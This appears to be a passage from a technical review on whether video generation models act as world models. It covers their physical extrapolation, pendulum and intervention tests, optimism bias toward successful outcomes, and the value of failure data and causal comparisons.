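Video generators are the largest black-box models of dynamics. Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) tested whether such models learn physical laws or imitate training examples. They trained video models from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of simple moving shapes, then measured the speeds in the generated clips. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had a velocity error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the measurement limit of 0.010. With speeds or sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427. Larger models and more clips of the same kind didn't reliably reduce this error.

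The models handled new combinations of familiar objects much better. Each scene contained four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and ten of these never appeared in training. Human judges found physical errors in 67 per cent of the clips of unseen combinations when the model had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A smaller model trained on all 60 made errors in 24 per cent of clips.

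Outside the training range, the models tended to copy the most similar training example. A model trained only on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse, apparently because the closest match was a fast ball going the other way. When all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue, a blue ball turned into a square. Filling part of a gap in the training speeds improved predictions inside the gap, even when the number of training clips stayed the same.

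Newer models do better when they start from broad pretraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video models to predict how a lamp swings from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used 5,206 simulated videos and an ordinary generative loss, which contains no physical equation. They then tested three properties of the motion:

- **Resonance.** The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
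- **The arc.** A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it must rise at both ends of its swing. Five models reproduced this.
- **Softening.** Wide swings take longer. The period is roughly T₀(1 + θ²/16), where θ is the widest angle in radians, and it is 7.1 per cent longer at 60° than at 10°. Five models reproduced this after seeing two seconds of a true swing.

Softening is the most impressive result, because the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in training. Most of the softening remained when the researchers replaced the two seconds of history with a swing whose period did not depend on its width, so the models weren't just continuing the rhythm they had seen.

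Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, only the Wan model reproduced the softening, in three of four sets of random samples. Hunyuan left the lamp frozen in mid-air, but it produced a proper swing when given two seconds of prior motion, which supplied the state. The single-frame test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that Hunyuan had not learned how a pendulum moves. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) similarly distinguishes improving what video models generate from finding out whether they already encode physical structure internally.

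Li and colleagues also found evidence that Wan was not copying the nearest training case. The pendulum's effective length ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training and from 0.70 to 1.76 metres in the tests. At the two extremes, the lengths implied by Wan's motion had a median error of at most 6.3 per cent, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away. Two models trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, but they extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 fits, while Wan extrapolated in all 36. When shown three lamps, the models trained from scratch merged the lamps into one.

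Kang and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, so pretraining probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Pretraining also weakens the claim of extrapolation. Internet video presumably includes pendulums of many lengths, so 1.76 metres may be missing only from the adaptation data.

Most of the models also predicted the effects of interventions well. Six seconds into a clip, the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking, a kind of change that was absent from the training records. Wan followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, four others followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27. This test favours black-box models, because an earthquake doesn't respond to the lamp and so can't be confounded with its motion. Brief events were harder to predict. In a version of Wan trained on several systems, a rocking block lost only 31 per cent of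 the rotational speed it should have lost on hitting the floor. CDL similarly missed arrows for rare collisions, and in both cases a short event may contribute too little to the average loss for the model to learn it.

Models used without adaptation do worse. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, asked three released video generators for specific physical values, such as a given strength of gravity, and recovered the actual values from the clips. In two of the three, the recovered value depended on the seed, the random number that starts the generation, and hardly at all on the request. A given seed consistently produced the same wrong gravity, and a different seed produced another, though the motion was smooth and plausible each time. This pattern doesn't match copying the nearest case or falling back on a single default. The gravity request came as text, so the model may have failed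 to connect the words to the motion. Whatever the cause, the result would be bad for a planner, because each simulated future could obey a different law.

*Apple-π* (2026) also reports that video models did worse when the result of one physical law was the starting point for another, as when an object falls and then collides with something. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws, which suggests they have trouble reading the state from realistic images.

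### Optimism after training on competent behaviour

Most recordings show people and robots doing things properly. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 videos of real accidents, such as falls and cooking mistakes, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. They then had four video models continue a subset of the videos. Human judges found the recorded accident in only 6.8 to 14.0 per cent of the continuations, because the models tended to continue with routine activity. Adding a written warning from a language model given only the footage before the cut raised the best result from 14.0 to 62.2 per cent, but the other three models reached only 9.3 to 19.4 per cent. Every clip leads to an accident, so a model that always predicted an accident would score well.

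Action-conditioned models make the same kind of error. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model generates a successful lift. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models that keep the car safely on the road when the given steering should take it off. Good drivers rarely steer off the road, so the log has almost no examples of that action (low overlap).

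To remedy this, they added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator, about 2 per cent of the total. One program drove well in the simulator, and another chose its steering and speed at random. They then used real scenes from a dataset absent from training to measure how far the car's path in the generated video strayed from the requested path. With expert actions, the error was 1.18 without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 0.58 for the real videos. For unsafe actions, human judges preferred the new model to earlier ones, both for realism and for how well the video followed the steering. The numerical comparison removed the good driving along with the random driving, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the random driving. *SAFER* (2026) gathers more systematic mistakes by recording a learning driver at several stages of its training, and by sometimes forcing an expert driver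 to brake when it would go, or to go when it would brake.

Xu and colleagues tested what kind of failure data helps most. They took successful robot demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then trained a released world model further on the results. On 484 held-out failures, a model trained only on the official data predicted success 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 43 per cent for four models trained on the altered runs. On a physical arm, the number of failures predicted as successes fell from 27 out of 30 to 10 and 12 in two retrained models.

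The type of failure mattered more than whether failures were included. With the number of failures and the amount of training held equal, the predicted values of successful and failed actions differed by 0.124 when the failures came from altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 when they came from the robot's own policy. This is probably because a policy fails mostly in difficult situations, so the model can predict failure from the situation and ignore the action. Altered demonstrations supply the missing overlap by showing different actions from the same starting point. Ross and Bagnell's method would also benefit from such data, since running the current policy doesn't by itself vary the action in each state.

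Optimism can also fall simply because the model predicts failure more often. In the main test, the share of successful actions that the model marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent, although its overall ability to tell success from failure improved. In another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also marked 99 per cent of successes as failures. The better predictions did not make the robot more successful in simulation, where it completed about 97 per cent of its tasks with or without the altered runs.

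### Comparisons with causal models

Kang, Maes, Khanbayov, Peddi, Yang and Xu and their colleagues compared black-box models with each other or with retrained versions of the same models. None of these published comparisons includes a learned causal transition model, so we can't conclude from these failures that a causal graph would have prevented them.

Li and colleagues compared Wan with the pendulum's true equation of motion. With the correct length, the equation was more accurate than Wan, with an error of 11.5 millimetres. With a wrong length, the equation's error rose to between 175 and 214 millimetres. Wan's error was 38 to 39 millimetres when given the same wrong length, because it estimated the length from the image. A causal model that estimated the length from the video might have combined the equation's accuracy with Wan's robustness to a wrong length, but the researchers didn't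 test one.

The benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues includes a causal method, RSC, alongside domain randomisation and methods that use learned dynamics. RSC uses an estimated causal mask to rewrite training records and weaken spurious correlations. The benchmark compares the resulting policies but doesn't measure whether the mask made predictions more accurate.

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on shared tasks, between ordinary world models and counterfactual models. An ordinary world model has to learn both what an action does and how often uncontrolled events, such as gusts of wind, occur. A counterfactual model starts from a recorded transition, which already reflects how the wind blew, and predicts only what another action would have changed. Kim and colleagues prove that this can take less data. In their experiments, counterfactual models were easier to learn and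 produced better policies when the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of actions.

Training such a model directly requires pairs of outcomes that share the same random events, which a simulator can supply. Without pairs, the researchers train an ordinary diffusion model, work out which random input would have produced the recorded outcome, and rerun the model with that input and a different action. Under their assumptions, the resulting prediction can be exact even if the original model assigns the wrong probabilities to the wind. This advantage comes from the recorded outcome, not from a sparse graph, so it helps an agent learn from past decisions but doesn't help a planner predict the future.
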